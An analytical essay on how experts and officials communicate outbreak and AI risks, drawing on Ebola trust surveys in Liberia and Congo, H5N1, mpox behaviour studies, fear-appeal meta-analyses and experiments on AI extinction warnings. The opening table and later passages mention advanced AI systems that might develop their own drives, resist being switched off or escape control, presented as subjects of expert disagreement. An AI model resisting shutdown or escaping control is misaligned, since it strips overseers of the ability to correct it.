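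| | Andes virus | H5N1 in raw milk | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides accept | Close contact is the usual way people infect one another | Heat destroys the virus, and nobody has linked a human case to drinking milk | Most agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Where they part | Whether a brief encounter can be enough | Whether to warn people before anyone has shown harm | Whether advanced systems will develop drives of their own and resist being switched off |
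| Why | One side describes the usual case, the other the exceptions | They disagree about who has to prove what | One side reasons from existing software, the other from far more capable systems |
| What would move the less worried | Several well-documented infections after brief contact | An infected raw-milk drinker who had been nowhere near animals | Systems that resist being switched off in ordinary use |
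| What would move the more worried | Tracing many brief contacts and finding no infections | Blood tests that find no infections among people who drank infected milk | Much more capable systems that accept being switched off, even when they can't tell that it is a test |

A report should also include roughly how many experts hold each view, to avoid false balance. Markon and Lemyre recommended explaining what a disagreement is about, but in their own messages they mentioned only that one existed. Support for this way of reporting disagreement therefore comes from reasoning and from experiments on its separate parts. The full format still needs to be tested against a plain statement that experts disagree.

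Reporting why experts disagree matters most when the two sides want different things. In Field's survey, people who wanted highly capable AI soon agreed more strongly that we can always turn it off than people who never wanted it built (averages of 3.4 and 1.8 out of five). Some may want AI soon because they think it is easy to control, and others may have let that wish shape their beliefs about control. The public can't tell which from a percentage, but a reporter can ask each expert what finding would change their mind. If an expert can't name one, the reporter should include that in the story.

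## Whom do people believe, and how is trust lost?

Most people can't test an expert's claim about a virus or an AI model, so when experts disagree, people have to judge the experts themselves. During the West African Ebola epidemic, three political scientists measured how such judgements related to people's behaviour in Liberia, where many suspected their government of inventing the disease.

### Trust and precautions in Monrovia

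From December 2014 to January 2015, interviewers questioned 1,572 adults in randomly chosen homes across Monrovia, Liberia's capital. Only 24 per cent trusted the government and 73 per cent called it corrupt (Blair, Morse and Tsai, *Public health and public trust*, 2017). The researchers scored each person's trust from 0 to 6, then estimated how people at the two ends of the scale would differ if they lived in the same neighbourhood and were alike in age, education and income.

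| Precaution or policy | Least trusting | Most trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a bucket of chlorinated water at home | 74% | 85% |
| Avoided physical contact | 80% | 89% |
| Obeyed the night curfew | 87% | 95% |
| Obeyed the ban on public gatherings | 74% | 91% |
| Supported the curfew | 61% | 91% |
| Supported burial by health workers | 49% | 63% |
| Supported cremation of the dead | 18% | 24% |

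All of these differences except the one for cremation were too large to explain by chance. But most of the least trusting people still took the precautions, and trust accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in compliance. Even a weak link can matter in an epidemic. By these figures, 26 per cent of the least trusting people had broken the ban on gatherings in the previous two weeks, nearly three times the share among the most trusting.

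Distrustful people understood Ebola at least as well as everyone else and could name slightly more of the ways it spreads, so ignorance did not explain the gap. The most trusting people were more likely to believe, wrongly, that someone can pass on Ebola before having symptoms (67 per cent against 57). A leaflet of facts would therefore have done little to persuade the people who broke the rules to follow them.

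Blair and colleagues stress that these are correlations. The survey also relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, and someone who likes the government may be more willing to tell an interviewer that they obeyed it. The survey began four months after the epidemic peaked, and some early doubters had probably changed their minds by then.

Trust was lower among people whom the epidemic had hurt, especially those who had seen uncollected bodies lying in the street. Blair and colleagues suspect a vicious circle, in which distrustful people take fewer precautions, suffer more and then trust the government even less. A later study supports part of this. In early 2018, Arthur, Horng and colleagues asked 1,433 people in three Liberian communities to recall how much they had trusted the government at five points in the epidemic (*Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations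 during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic*, 2022). In the town with the most cases, trust had fallen between the start and the peak. Respondents were recalling feelings from three or four years earlier, so the exact size of the fall is doubtful.

The government had also given people reasons for distrust. In August 2014 residents of West Point, a Monrovia slum, looted a health centre and took Ebola patients out of it. The government quarantined the whole area, and when residents protested, its forces fired into the crowd and a teenage boy died.

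In Monrovia, people who trusted international aid organisations were no more likely than others to follow the Ebola rules, which complicates the usual advice to find a trusted messenger. Far more respondents trusted these organisations (73 per cent) than trusted the government. But the government had imposed the curfew and the burial teams, and trusting aid organisations apparently did not make people accept either.

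### Volunteers who gave out their addresses

In the summer of 2014, Liberia's health ministry sent its own staff door to door to explain Ebola. They met disbelief and sometimes violence, and rumours spread that strangers were poisoning wells to raise the death toll. In the Monrovia survey, 38 per cent of people recalled thinking in July that Ebola was "a lie just so the government could get money" from foreign donors.

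The government then recruited residents to visit people in their own neighbourhoods. The volunteers trained for a day or two, wore official T-shirts or badges, and urged people to report symptoms and accept the rules. *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings* (Tsai, Morse and Blair, 2020) compared people who remembered a visit, about 40 per cent of the sample, with others in the same community who didn't. Those who remembered one were 9 percentage points more likely to trust the ministry, 10 points less likely to have attended a gathering, and 26 points more likely to support burial by government workers. That last difference is nearly twice the 14-point gap between the most and least trusting people in the table.

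The visits were not assigned at random, so volunteers may have called more often on households that already trusted the government, or those households may have remembered the visits better. To check, Tsai and colleagues interviewed 610 of the same people again in March 2015. People who had trusted the government in December were no more likely than others to report a visit over the next three months, which is evidence against both explanations. Trust in the ministry rose about 10 points more among people visited that winter than among the rest, though the estimate is rough because it rests on so few people.

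Only 30 per cent of people who reported a visit had known any of the visitors before, so prior acquaintance doesn't fully explain the volunteers' success. At first, people insulted many of the volunteers and threw stones at them. In about 80 interviews, volunteers and other local organisers described how they had won people over. They pointed out to residents that they were still poor. One asked people who accused him of selling them to the government, "would I still be wearing slippers?" Others took residents to see where they lived or wrote their phone numbers on walls, so that people could find them if they turned out to be lying.

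Tsai and colleagues conclude that residents believed the volunteers because they could watch and punish them. This explanation is convincing, but it comes mostly from the volunteers themselves, who may have had a flattering view of why they succeeded. The researchers also oversampled communities where volunteers had been most active. Interviews with residents who had refused to listen would have tested the explanation better.

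### Eastern Congo

A similar pattern appeared in the Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. For *Institutional trust and misinformation in the response to the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak*, Vinck and colleagues (2019) interviewed 961 adults in North Kivu province. About a third (349) trusted local authorities to represent their interests, and about a quarter (230) thought the outbreak was not real. People who distrusted the authorities or did not believe the outbreak was real were less likely to accept a vaccine or take other precautions.

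The team returned months later. In the city of Beni, 82 per cent said they would accept vaccination and new cases had fallen almost to zero, Medical Xpress (2019) reported. In Butembo, where infections remained high, 38 per cent said they would. Phuong Pham, one of the researchers, credited the change in Beni to hard work and residents who began to cooperate. Cooperation may well have reduced cases, but falling cases could also have persuaded people to cooperate, and two cities are too few to separate these effects.

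The same region now has the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. Authorities declared it on 15 May 2026, and by 2 December there had been 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers have followed up 79 to 84 per cent of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95. WHO lists community fear among the reasons for the shortfall, along with fighting, displacement, poor transport and patchy phone networks.

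Funerals caused some of the worst clashes. In late May authorities banned large wakes and took over the burial of suspected victims. Residents then set fire to a treatment tent belonging to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and 18 people with suspected Ebola left (allAfrica, *Ebola, Hantavirus, Diphtheria*, 2026). In another village, people threatened a burial team and said they would call armed rebels if it stayed (allAfrica, *Faith, Fear and Trust*, 2026). WHO's 2014 burial protocol advises teams not to begin until the family agrees.

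International responders reacted to the tent fire with more education and rumour correction. In allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak* (2026), the physician Sriram Shamasunder objected that this approach assumed people were resisting because they did not understand the disease. He attributed the resistance to a long history of outsiders keeping colonised people healthy enough to work while extracting the region's wealth.

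Surveys from 2026 partly bear him out. In October the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, found that nearly all the people it questioned in North Kivu knew about Ebola, but 85 per cent said mistrust of the response teams would keep them from seeking care (International Rescue Committee, *IRC finds 85% of people surveyed say mistrust of responders would keep…*). Without the sample size or the wording of the question, it is safest to conclude only that a great many people said this.

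Misunderstanding was more common in Ituri, the first province affected, at least early on. ActionAid UK's *1 in 3 people in Ituri believe Ebola is not real* reports a quick assessment in May, in which only 34 per cent could name three ways the virus spreads. The headline overstates the charity's finding, which was that 64 per cent believed Ebola was real and had no spiritual or mystical cause. The other 36 per cent may include people who thought it was real but blamed witchcraft. Some residents told the charity's staff that people thought the disease had been invented to make money, a suspicion Liberians had also voiced twelve years earlier.

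Violence against health workers is a poor measure of distrust. WHO had verified 81 attacks on health care by 12 November, but eastern Congo is a war zone, where armed groups can attack a village for reasons unrelated to Ebola. Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning* (2026) reported that an armed attack a week earlier killed 66 civilians, including three health workers. The fighting can still damage trust if responders arrive with soldiers, and Human Rights Watch's *DR Congo* (2026) urged the government to limit the role of security forces in the response.

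### Competence, honesty and interest

People who can't check a claim can still ask whether the speaker knows the subject and usually tells the truth, and what the speaker gains from being believed. The Liberian volunteers mainly changed residents' views of the health ministry's honesty and motives. Residents they visited were 8 points less likely to call the ministry corrupt, but no more likely to think it could provide good care.

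Bayes's rule shows why a speaker's interest matters. Suppose a resident of Monrovia thinks there is an even chance that Ebola is real. The resident is sure the ministry would announce a real epidemic, but suspects that if there were none, it would still announce one four times in five to get foreign aid. Hearing the announcement should raise the resident's belief only from 50 to 56 per cent. If the resident instead heard the news from a neighbour, belief should rise to 91 per cent, assuming the neighbour would certainly report a real epidemic but would report a false one only one time in ten. The resident might trust the neighbour more because a neighbour who lied could easily be held to account.

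The resident in this example is reasoning well from a low opinion of the ministry, and repeating the announcement would hardly help. An official in that position has to lower the listener's estimate of how likely the official is to lie. Officials can do this by offering to face punishment for lying, or by saying something that makes them lose money or status.

### Doctors and dairy farms

In a survey during the 2024 outbreak of H5N1 bird flu, 76 per cent of American respondents said they trusted their doctor for health information, more than trusted the CDC, health departments, or family and friends (CUNY SPH's *U.S. physicians are trusted sources of guidance amid H5N1 outbreak*). Trust was similar among urban and rural respondents, but significantly lower among Black and Hispanic respondents than among white ones.

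Family doctors, like the Liberian volunteers, have some accountability to the people they advise. Patients can find them again, and doctors who gave bad advice would lose patients. The question was about health information in general, though, and a doctor may know little about a virus that so few Americans have caught. The people at greatest risk may not have a doctor to ask. About half of hired dairy workers are immigrants, and some are wary of anyone connected with the government.

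Distrust also affects the information flowing the other way, because health officials depend on farmers and workers to report infections. *Building trust before the next crisis* (Togami, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drew on written comments and a two-hour public discussion with a dairy executive, an egg industry official, a safety educator and a state veterinarian. A farmer who reports a sick herd may face quarantine, lost customers and a damaged reputation. A worker who reports a fever may lose wages or a job. Both know more about what they could lose by reporting than about the benefits.

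Togami and colleagues therefore want governments to announce fair compensation early in an outbreak and to make paid sick leave and health care easier to get. They also warn that when a farm shuts out visitors to keep the virus from spreading, people may think it is hiding something. Their evidence comes from the experience of a few people and does not measure how many cases farms conceal. But an Australian study they cite found that farmers who trusted the authorities more were also more willing to report a suspected disease.

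### Danger as a sales pitch

People usually suspect officials of playing down the danger of an outbreak, whereas critics of AI companies suspect them of playing up the danger of AI. Alexander sorts this accusation into three versions. In one, companies use the danger to advertise their products, since a program able to kill everyone must also be capable of office work. In another, talk of extinction distracts people from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which companies frighten governments into rules that only a few large firms can meet.

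Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) that a warning can serve as advertising whatever the speaker intends. He allows that the risks may be real and doesn't accuse Coxon of lying. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings worth around a trillion dollars, and investors at that price need to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful.

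Alexander's main reply is that researchers with nothing to sell share the concern. Most of the 1,580 people in the 2024 AI Impacts survey were academics without company ties, and 72 per cent of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies made the danger up, because a sceptic can ignore everything the companies say and still find many worried experts. It is weaker evidence that the danger is real, since independent researchers can share a mistake. Alexander also writes that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those in companies, which these figures do not show. He does not compare the two groups, and he counts Hinton as unaffiliated although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger.

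His other reply is that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, can't have invented the fear to promote the company, because he was discussing it before the company existed. In a debate in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped companies racing to build advanced AI could be made to cooperate on safety.

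That establishes where the belief came from, but not how the company uses it now. A sincere belief can also be profitable, and a firm can choose when and how forcefully to voice it. The early dates are also not very surprising, because people who thought in 2013 that AI would be powerful enough to end humanity were more likely than others to found AI companies. We should therefore expect such founders to be sincere, but their sincerity isn't evidence that they are right.

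Neither reply does much to answer the regulatory charge, because a company can sincerely fear AI and still ask for a rule that hurts its smaller rivals. Legislators can deal with this without knowing anyone's motives by asking who would bear the cost of a proposed rule and whether it would bind the company that proposed it. Likewise, finding out whether stories about extinction crowd out stories about fraud or water would require studying newspapers rather than Amodei's past.

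People who gave up money to speak are harder to dismiss. Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million. By the reasoning in the Monrovia example, a listener should think it unlikely that either man would have risked so much money to say something he didn't believe. Both could still be wrong, and both gained an audience, but their warnings are hard to explain as attempts to make money.

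Talk of danger may put customers off rather than attract them. Catherina Gioino, an editor at Fortune, argues this in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026). Airlines learned by the 1930s to keep mountains, night flying and maintenance out of their advertisements, because each might remind passengers of a crash. Gioino argues that Amodei likewise reminds people that AI is unsafe each time he mentions safety. Serazio and Gioino may both be right about different audiences. Amodei has told Fortune that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate customers, but it could unsettle everybody else. Neither writer offers data that isolate the effect of the warnings.

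Gioino's advice would help a company sell tickets, but it would be a bad way to inform the public. Airlines don't need to say much about crashes in their advertisements because governments certify aircraft and independent investigators publish what went wrong. If AI companies stopped talking about danger, much of what they know about their unreleased models would never become public.

### Can employees speak freely?

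People outside the labs learn much of what they know about AI dangers from employees and outside evaluators, so they have an interest in how freely the two can talk. Suppose a lab fires some of its safety researchers and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they were fired for being candid with outside evaluators.

Both accounts could be partly true. The lab could have enforced a genuine confidentiality rule, and its remaining staff could still conclude that speaking to evaluators is risky. Companies need such rules, since a leaked security weakness can help an attacker. Whether the researchers had broken a reasonable one would depend on what they shared, with whom, and what the policy said. The public would have only the two parties' accounts, but an outside investigator with access to the messages could publish a finding without revealing the secrets.

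Such dismissals would affect what the public can learn even if the lab had been entirely within its rights. If worried employees would speak up freely, their silence is evidence that there is little to worry about, but it is much weaker evidence if they expect to lose their jobs, because they may then keep quiet whether or not they are worried. Health officials face the same problem when a dairy farmer expects to lose customers after reporting a sick cow. The risk of such losses makes the few warnings that do emerge more believable, but it also makes it likelier that some never emerge.

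### Who could vouch for a warning about AI?

The public's opinion of AI has been getting worse. Gioino cites a 2026 Gallup survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, and trust in businesses' use of AI fell after two years of gains. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. These polls are a poor guide to whom people believe about AI's dangers. Someone who doesn't trust a chatbot's answers might readily believe its maker's warning that it is dangerous, because the warning agrees with what they already think, while others might reject both.

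Respondents in the Vienna survey trusted scientists most on hantavirus. University researchers without shares in an AI company would have a similar advantage on AI, but they usually can't examine a model before its release. Company employees can, but they have the most to gain or lose. Government testers and outside evaluators combine access with some independence, if companies let them see the models and don't control what they publish. They can help the public judge their access and independence by stating who pays them, what they were allowed to test and what they were refused.

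Few people will read such a report, so most would have to hear about it from someone they know. The Liberian volunteers, who were not virologists, told their neighbours what the ministry had said and staked their own reputations on it. A school's computer technician or a company's security officer could do the same with a warning about AI-assisted fraud, and colleagues could complain to them if the advice was bad. Most family doctors know no more about superintelligence than their patients do, so using their popularity to warn people about it would be a mistake.

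The volunteers also had the advantage that their neighbours could see within weeks that the sick were dying and that nobody had poisoned the wells. A researcher who predicts human extinction within ten years can offer that kind of check only on shorter-term forecasts.

Even a trusted messenger may not be able to persuade people to accept a law. The aid organisations in Monrovia were popular, but trust in them was not associated with obeying the government's curfew. Americans might similarly believe a university scientist about AI and still reject restrictions from a government they distrust. Researchers could test part of this by attributing the same warning, word for word, to a chief executive, an employee who had given up shares, a professor and a government tester, then asking readers whether they believed it and whether they would support the rule it recommended.

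## What do people do after a warning?

People who believe a warning may take precautions, ask their government to act, put the subject out of their minds or carry on as before. Psychologists have studied this choice mainly through fear appeals, messages that describe the harm people will suffer unless they follow some advice. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is one example. Warnings about AI frighten people too, but few include advice an ordinary reader could follow.

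### The extended parallel process model

Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, set out the best-known account of fear appeals, the extended parallel process model, in 1992. In this model, people first judge a threat by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* gives the example of people considering how likely they are to catch the virus and how badly it would hurt them. Under the model, people who judge the threat to be small ignore the warning, as *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a study of warning labels on sweets, explains.

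People judge the advice only after they have judged the threat to be serious and become afraid. Witte divides efficacy into response efficacy, the belief that the recommended step works, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can take it. People who hold both beliefs try to control the danger, for example by looking for information or deciding to get vaccinated. People who lack either belief are still afraid, so they try to control the fear instead. According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, they may avoid the subject, play down the danger or reject the message.

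If Witte is right, making a message more frightening should help when people trust the advice and do harm when they don't. Smerecnik and Ruiter (2010) tested this with messages about HIV. Some readers learned that condoms prevent infection, and others learned that people can become infected even while using one. In the first group, a more frightening message strengthened people's intentions to protect themselves (d = 0.76). In the second group, it weakened those intentions slightly (d = −0.19). Each comparison included only 30 people, so chance could easily explain the second result.

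### What the meta-analyses found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by d = 0.29. With an effect of that size, a random person who saw the more frightening message would follow the advice more closely than a random person who didn't about 58 per cent of the time. Messages worked better if they included a statement about efficacy or recommended something people need do only once, such as getting vaccinated. In the 71 samples that measured how afraid people felt, the messages raised fear by a full standard deviation, much more than they moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

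Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Messages without an efficacy statement had weaker effects, but they did not make people behave worse. This contradicts the more pessimistic half of Witte's model, though Witte and Allen's earlier *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. Both findings could be correct if some people turn away from a message while others act on it, leaving a small positive average.

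Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of efficacy separately in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had an effect of d = 0.35 when they told people the recommended step works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people they could manage the step made no difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without). The messages also differed in other ways, and only one experiment varied self-efficacy on its own. The two meta-analyses share many studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

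The effect also varied with the subject of the message, from 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight to only 0.06 for environmental and social problems. One possible reason is that having a mole checked protects people whatever their neighbours do, while saving energy hardly affects the climate unless millions of others do it too. Bigsby and Albarracín did not test this explanation, but if it is right, warnings about AI catastrophe belong in the group with the smallest effect.

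Most of this research measures what people say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. *Threatening communication*, by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, accepted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, and found six.

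### Mpox in the summer of 2022

During the mpox outbreak that led WHO to declare an emergency in July 2022, health agencies told the men most at risk what they could change. WHO called on men who have sex with men to limit their number of partners, according to *Sexual behaviors, cannabis, alcohol and monkeypox infection*. The CDC also suggested less skin-to-skin and face-to-face contact, and keeping some clothes on during sex. Men could follow this advice before they could get a vaccine.

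Between 5 and 15 August 2022, the CDC and its academic partners surveyed 824 American men who had sex with men. Delaney, Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *Strategies Adopted by Gay, Bisexual, and Other Men*, reported that 48 per cent had reduced their number of partners since learning of the mpox outbreak. Fifty per cent had reduced one-time encounters, and 50 per cent had reduced sex with people they met on dating apps or at sex venues. These percentages exclude men who said the question did not apply to them. Only 8 per cent used condoms more often, which makes sense because condoms cover little of the skin through which mpox spreads.

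The answers broadly fit Witte's model. Fifty-three per cent of the men were somewhat or very concerned about catching mpox, and 82 per cent felt confident that they could protect themselves. Among the confident men, 23 per cent had received a vaccine dose, compared with 10 per cent of the others, though the vaccine may have made them confident. Access also mattered, since more than a quarter of the unvaccinated men had already tried to get a dose. Twelve per cent of Black men had received one, compared with 27 per cent of Hispanic men, and men in cities were nearly five times as likely as men in rural areas to have had one.

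The survey can't show that official messages caused the changes, because nobody asked the men whether they had seen any. Eleven per cent knew someone who had been diagnosed with mpox, which may have been a stronger warning than any official message. Only about a quarter of the men invited took part, and those who were worried about mpox may have been more likely to respond.

It is even harder to say how much the changes contributed to the later fall in cases. *Modeling the Impact of Sexual Networks in the Transmission of Monkeypox virus* (Spicknall, Pollock and colleagues, 2022), a CDC simulation study, found that one-time partnerships made up less than 3 per cent of daily partnerships but accounted for about half of transmission. In the simulation, cutting one-time partnerships by 40 per cent reduced the share of men infected by 20 to 31 per cent. The survey shows that half the men cut down,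 but not by how much. If those men had as many one-time encounters as the other half, they would have had to give up four in five of them to produce a 40 per cent cut overall.

Cases would probably have slowed somewhat anyway. The virus infected many of the men with the most partners early on, and most of them then became immune. In France, the number of partners that new patients reported fell between May and July. *Mpox outbreak in France* explains that men may have been following the advice, or the virus may have been moving to men who already had fewer partners. Vaccination also helped. A systematic review, *Prevention of sexual transmission of mpox*, found no randomised trials that could separate these causes.

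### Naming the group at risk

Officials also had to decide whether to say that nearly all the mpox cases were among men who have sex with men. Saying only that anyone can catch it, which is true, might have led the men in most danger to underestimate their risk and everyone else to worry too much. In Witte's terms, those men would have judged the threat to be small and stopped listening.

But naming the group could also cause harm. Men who expect blame may avoid clinics, and people outside the group may decide they are safe. In *I Know They're Going to Weaponize This*, Black and Latino men described cutting back on sex and social life during the mpox outbreak. They also described stigma, some of it from other gay and bisexual people. One man said he was avoiding mpox as he had avoided HIV decades earlier, and for men with that history, both the advice and the fear of how others would react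 were familiar.

The CDC's advice named the kinds of contact that spread the virus, so it was useful to anyone who had such contact. Delaney and colleagues recommended tailored and respectful messages for men who have sex with men, so they thought messages could address the group without stigmatizing it. This seems the best compromise, though nobody tested it against blunter or vaguer wording.

Many of the precautions did not last. Researchers running a clinical trial in France and the Netherlands asked 146 men whether mpox had affected their sexual behaviour or drug use in the previous six months. The estimated share saying yes fell from 42 per cent in November 2022 to 6 per cent in September 2024, according to *The impact of the COVID-19 and mpox outbreaks on behaviours*. Returning to normal was reasonable for men who were vaccinated and saw few cases around them. But precautions that people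 can keep up for one summer may not suit a danger that lasts for years.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Experiments on AI warnings have mostly measured worry. Critics say extinction warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent.

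The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe. The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could explain.

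This is good evidence that a person can worry about both. But people answering a questionnaire consider each risk in turn and don't have to choose between them, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

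### What changes people's minds

A longer warning can change some opinions in one sitting. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 815 Americans read several pages about AI and answer questions before and after. Most read neutral explanations, some of which described AI in human terms, such as "thinking". The human terms made little or no difference. Another 97 of the 815 read a packet of published articles on catastrophic risks, which the researchers called "Doomsday".

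After reading the packet, these 97 people had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which give how many times more probable the data are if the packet had an effect than if it had none. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The safety testing result is less secure than it looks, because people answered different questions about testing before and after reading, in a fixed order. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet made people more worried about losing control of AI, the subject of many such warnings.

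The audience at the Harvard talk already thought the risk was high when it arrived. Soares argued for about 15 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone, and then Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered Kestin and Soares's surveys both before and after the talk, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, though 54 of them did not change their answer. The share agreeing that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and the share agreeing strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

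Estimates changed most among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no comparison group. Some may also have felt that the speaker expected higher numbers the second time.

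Stories can raise concern, as arguments can. Researchers tested short stories on 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. The stories covered four dangers: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the harm. All the stories increased concern, but the ones about a single victim increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about an imaginary victim of a nerve agent. A story about one victim can therefore make a danger vivid before it has happened, but it doesn't show readers how likely the danger is.

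### Which warnings make people want to act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages people found most compelling as a reason to do something such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

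The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues openly for mobilising the public to demand limits on AI. That does not make the result wrong, since campaigners have good reason to find out what works, and many who campaign about AI would have preferred messages about extinction to do better. The larger problem is that the method only ranks messages, so one that comes last may still move people. Participants also did not have to sign anything or write to anyone.

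Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. One line about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero, the middle of the scale. Three different extinction messages might also have scored better.

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because people avoid reminders of death. They cite terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against awareness of their own mortality. But Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death, and the data supported none of them. Laboratory participants must read what they are given, though, so people might still scroll past such a message at home. In the October test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, even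 though such weapons can also kill on a huge scale. People may find it easier to imagine a weapon, or what a government would do about one, than a machine that escapes control.

The studies measured different things, and none of them reported what people did afterwards.

| Study | Belief or concern | Priority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Catastrophe seemed more possible, with no consistent fall in concern about present harms | Rankings collected, but no results in the article's main text | Petition questions asked, but no results in the main text |
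| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday readers | Worse opinion of AI's effect on society | No measure | No measure |
| Kestin and Soares | Average estimate up 6 points | Agreement up from 93% to 96% | No measure |
| Stories about victims | Concern up, most for a single victim | No measure | No measure |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No measure | No measure | Extinction ranked last of six themes as a reason to act |

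Warnings can raise concern within minutes, but these studies barely tested whether that concern leads to action. In the fear-appeal research, messages also had a much larger effect on fear than on people's intentions or behavior.

### Believing in catastrophe and carrying on

In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Public First polled 2,064 adults for POLITICO just after the warnings of September 2026, and 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday do so. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) compares these figures with the turnout at the largest AI safety protest up to that time, when about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, and concludes that the belief has changed almost nothing.

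The gap is probably real, but this evidence makes it look larger than it is. The march took place in February, six months before Coxon resigned, and in a different country from the polls. The article also notes that AI was not among the sixteen worries in a March Gallup survey, but respondents couldn't choose a worry that wasn't listed. The article suggests that fear rose in September, but the two polls don't show this because they used different questions. Counting marchers also leaves out people who write letters, give money or vote differently.

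The belief may also be weaker than it sounds. Neither question gave a date, and someone who thinks AI will destroy humanity in three hundred years has no reason to change their plans. In the POLITICO poll, 26 of the 63 percentage points came from people who chose only "moderate". Someone can fear superintelligence and still use a chatbot, since one person stopping will not noticeably slow the technology. According to the article, 85 per cent of chatbot users in the YouGov survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

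In Witte's model, people who feel an urgent threat but see no step that would work control their fear by not thinking about the threat. But someone who has calmly concluded that nothing they do will matter would also do nothing. Researchers could tell these two groups apart by giving people the same warning with and without a credible step, then counting how many took it. People controlling their fear would also avoid the subject, for example by declining to read more.

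### What would a protective step be?

People can take steps on their own against some AI dangers. Someone who gets a panicked call in a relative's voice, asking for money, can hang up and call the relative's usual number. Parents can find out which chatbots their children talk to. Like airing out a shed to prevent hantavirus, these steps work even if nobody else takes them. But no household can protect itself from an AI system that kills everyone. Coxon told the BBC that some colleagues had looked at property in the countryside, which might help in a lesser disaster but not in the one he was warning about.

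Civic steps include joining a campaign group or raising the matter at work. They matter most for people who work on AI, who can refuse to do some research, report what they see or resign. Coxon was appealing mainly to them. Like the mpox advice, his warning was aimed at people who could change their own behaviour, though the rest of the public heard it too.

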